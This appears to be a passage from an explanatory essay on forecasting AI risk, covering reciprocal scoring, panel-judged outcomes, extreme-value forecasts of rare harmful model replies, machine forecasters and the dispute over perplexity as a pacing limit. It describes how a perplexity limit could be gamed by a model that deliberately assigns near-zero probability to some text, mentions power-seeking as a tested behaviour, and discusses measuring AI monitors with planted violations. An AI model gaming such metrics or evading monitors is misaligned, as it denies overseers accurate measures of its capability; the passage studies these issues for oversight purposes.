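When an outcome is decades away, an organiser can use reciprocal scoring, as the 2022 tournament did, and reward forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say. If the members of each group think the other is trying to find the truth, their best prediction of its answer is their own honest estimate. In 2021 Ezra Karger and three colleagues tested the method on questions that did resolve, and found that it produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring.

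The weakness is that two groups can share a mistake. Write each group's forecast as the truth plus an error that both share, plus an error of its own:

first forecast − second forecast = first group's own error − second group's own error

If both groups are 5 points too low for the same reason, the shared error cancels out and both get perfect scores. This is a serious danger in AI forecasting, because forecasters have mostly erred in the same direction on questions that have resolved.

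Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using private information. Suppose someone has good evidence that a risk is 10% but expects the other group, which hasn't seen it, to say 1%. Under a squared-error score, that person would expect a penalty of 0.0081 for reporting 10% and none for reporting 1%. Organisers can reduce the problem by making forecasters share their evidence first, but this makes the two groups less independent. The method is therefore better for encouraging effort than for deciding who is right.

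#### Letting a later panel decide

A panel can also judge the outcome at a set date. This suits questions with no single measurement, such as whether AI progress has been slow or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute used this approach for its expert panel, and in November 2025 it corrected its account of the results.

The institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. Readers pointed out that the experts had instead predicted what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that the world most closely resembled the rapid scenario. The institute changed its wording to match the question.

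The two quantities can be very different. One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and 77% a slower one. Another might see a 23% chance that everyone chooses it and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both would answer 23%, but the first gives a rapid majority no chance. A scenario can also be the closest of three descriptions without being accurate.

Organisers can fix this by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will choose a scenario. A harder problem is that the forecasters may also be the judges, which gives them a reason to see the world as they predicted it. A separate group of judges would help, as would publishing the evidence they must consider. Even then, the panel can only give an opinion about what happened, and if humanity went extinct there would be no panel to give one.

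### Extrapolating from small tests to large deployments

A safety test might use thousands of queries, while a popular model answers billions. If 1,000 test queries produce no harmful reply, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or three million harmful replies per billion queries. Developers need a way to estimate the frequency of behaviour that is too rare to appear in the test.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) starts from the chance that each query will produce a particular harmful reply. Researchers can calculate this chance without seeing the model produce the reply, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of the reply's text. Most queries have a negligible chance, but a few have a much larger one.

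The method uses extreme-value statistics, which engineers also use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a shorter record. Each query with a chance p of producing the reply gets the score

score = −ln(−ln p)

Among the riskiest queries, the share above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises. The score of the single riskiest query therefore increases by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose that amount is 0.405, which shrinks −ln p by a third each time:

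| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful reply to the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in about 460 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in about 60 |

A developer who saw only the first two rows might think the model is safe, even though the trend points to trouble at a million queries. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as in the test, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power. These forecasts are the closest AI risk forecasting has come to the Gutenberg–Richter law for earthquakes.

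Extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, far beyond the range tested. The forecast also assumes that future queries will resemble those in the test, but people who want harmful answers will search for queries that work. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage or running small trial releases. Developers could also track the riskiest query in real time during deployment and update the forecast.

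The method estimates how often a model will produce a behaviour, but harm also depends on other things. For example, no sample of queries would have revealed the configuration error that connected Anthropic's tests to the internet.

### Machine forecasters

AI systems can now match teams of professional forecasters on short-run questions, and they can answer far more of them. An organiser could have an AI system estimate the probability of every branch of a conditional tree each morning, which no panel of experts would agree to do.

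Machines also make it practical to check forecasts for consistency. In the sabotage example, the conditional estimates implied a 3% chance of catastrophe. If a machine gave the same conditional estimates but put the overall chance at 5%, at least one of its answers would be wrong. Developers can find such contradictions without waiting until 2100 and use them to improve the machine, although consistent forecasts can still all be wrong.

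An AI testing centre could also use a machine forecaster to measure how difficult forecasting is. It would keep the forecaster unchanged, as ECMWF does with a weather model, give it fresh data every quarter, and check whether newer forecasters beat it by a growing margin.

The main danger is shared bias. Different models learn from much the same text, so averaging their forecasts may remove little of their error. They can also inherit human mistakes. For example, Claude, like human forecasters, did not expect the proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence on a question about AI, and reciprocal scoring between them would be weaker still.

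### The dispute over perplexity

Forecasters also need a measure that lasts longer than a benchmark. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, a version of the loss that scaling laws predict:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 2.2 gives a perplexity of 9, meaning the model's prediction of the next piece of text is as uncertain as a choice among nine equally likely options. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures and suggested that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they had reached set milestones in understanding and monitoring AI.

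OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not propose a first limit or say who would check compliance.

Perplexity is useful for forecasting because it has no benchmark ceiling, developers can measure it with few resources, and it falls along a predictable curve. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete.

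On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures too and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

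The evidence supports his first point. Lorica cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At the recent rate of 14 index points a year, that difference equals about 19 months of progress. Much of the gap came from reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the effect more broadly. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would slow their progress from 14 points a year to about 7 at best. Ivanov is unsure it would, especially once a limit gave companies a reason to put all their effort into other methods.

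To show how a limit on perplexity could be gamed, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give any text containing that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. In a less obvious version, one piece of text in 1,000 contains a Z and the model gives each of those a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰. Its loss would rise by about 0.2, although it would be hardly less useful.

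Companies can also change the measure without meaning to cheat. Suppose one model reads text in pieces of four characters with a loss of 2.2 per piece, and another reads it in pieces of five with a loss of 2.6. The second has a higher perplexity per piece (13.5 against 9), but it is the better predictor because its loss per character is lower (0.52 against 0.55). Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could make companies' results comparable by using a shared set of test text. They also want auditors to inspect training methods and look for hidden abilities.

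These problems are a form of reflexivity. Perplexity is informative now partly because companies have had no reason to distort it, and a binding limit would give them one. A limit could also create a break in the trend. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could then advance very quickly if the limit were lifted or violated. Perplexity would stay flat until the jump. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because it would provide more time and could be improved, and they would favour it more if it also restricted research into better training methods.

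Forecasters can use perplexity without being limited by it if they also track other measures. Lorica suggests watching AI's share of the work of developing new models, and whether people are getting better at monitoring these systems. Companies could measure how good their monitoring is by planting known violations among ordinary transcripts. If monitors catch 150 of 200 planted violations, their detection rate is 75%, give or take 6 points. If the same monitors found 30 real incidents, that would suggest about 40 in total, provided the real ones are no harder to spot than the planted ones.
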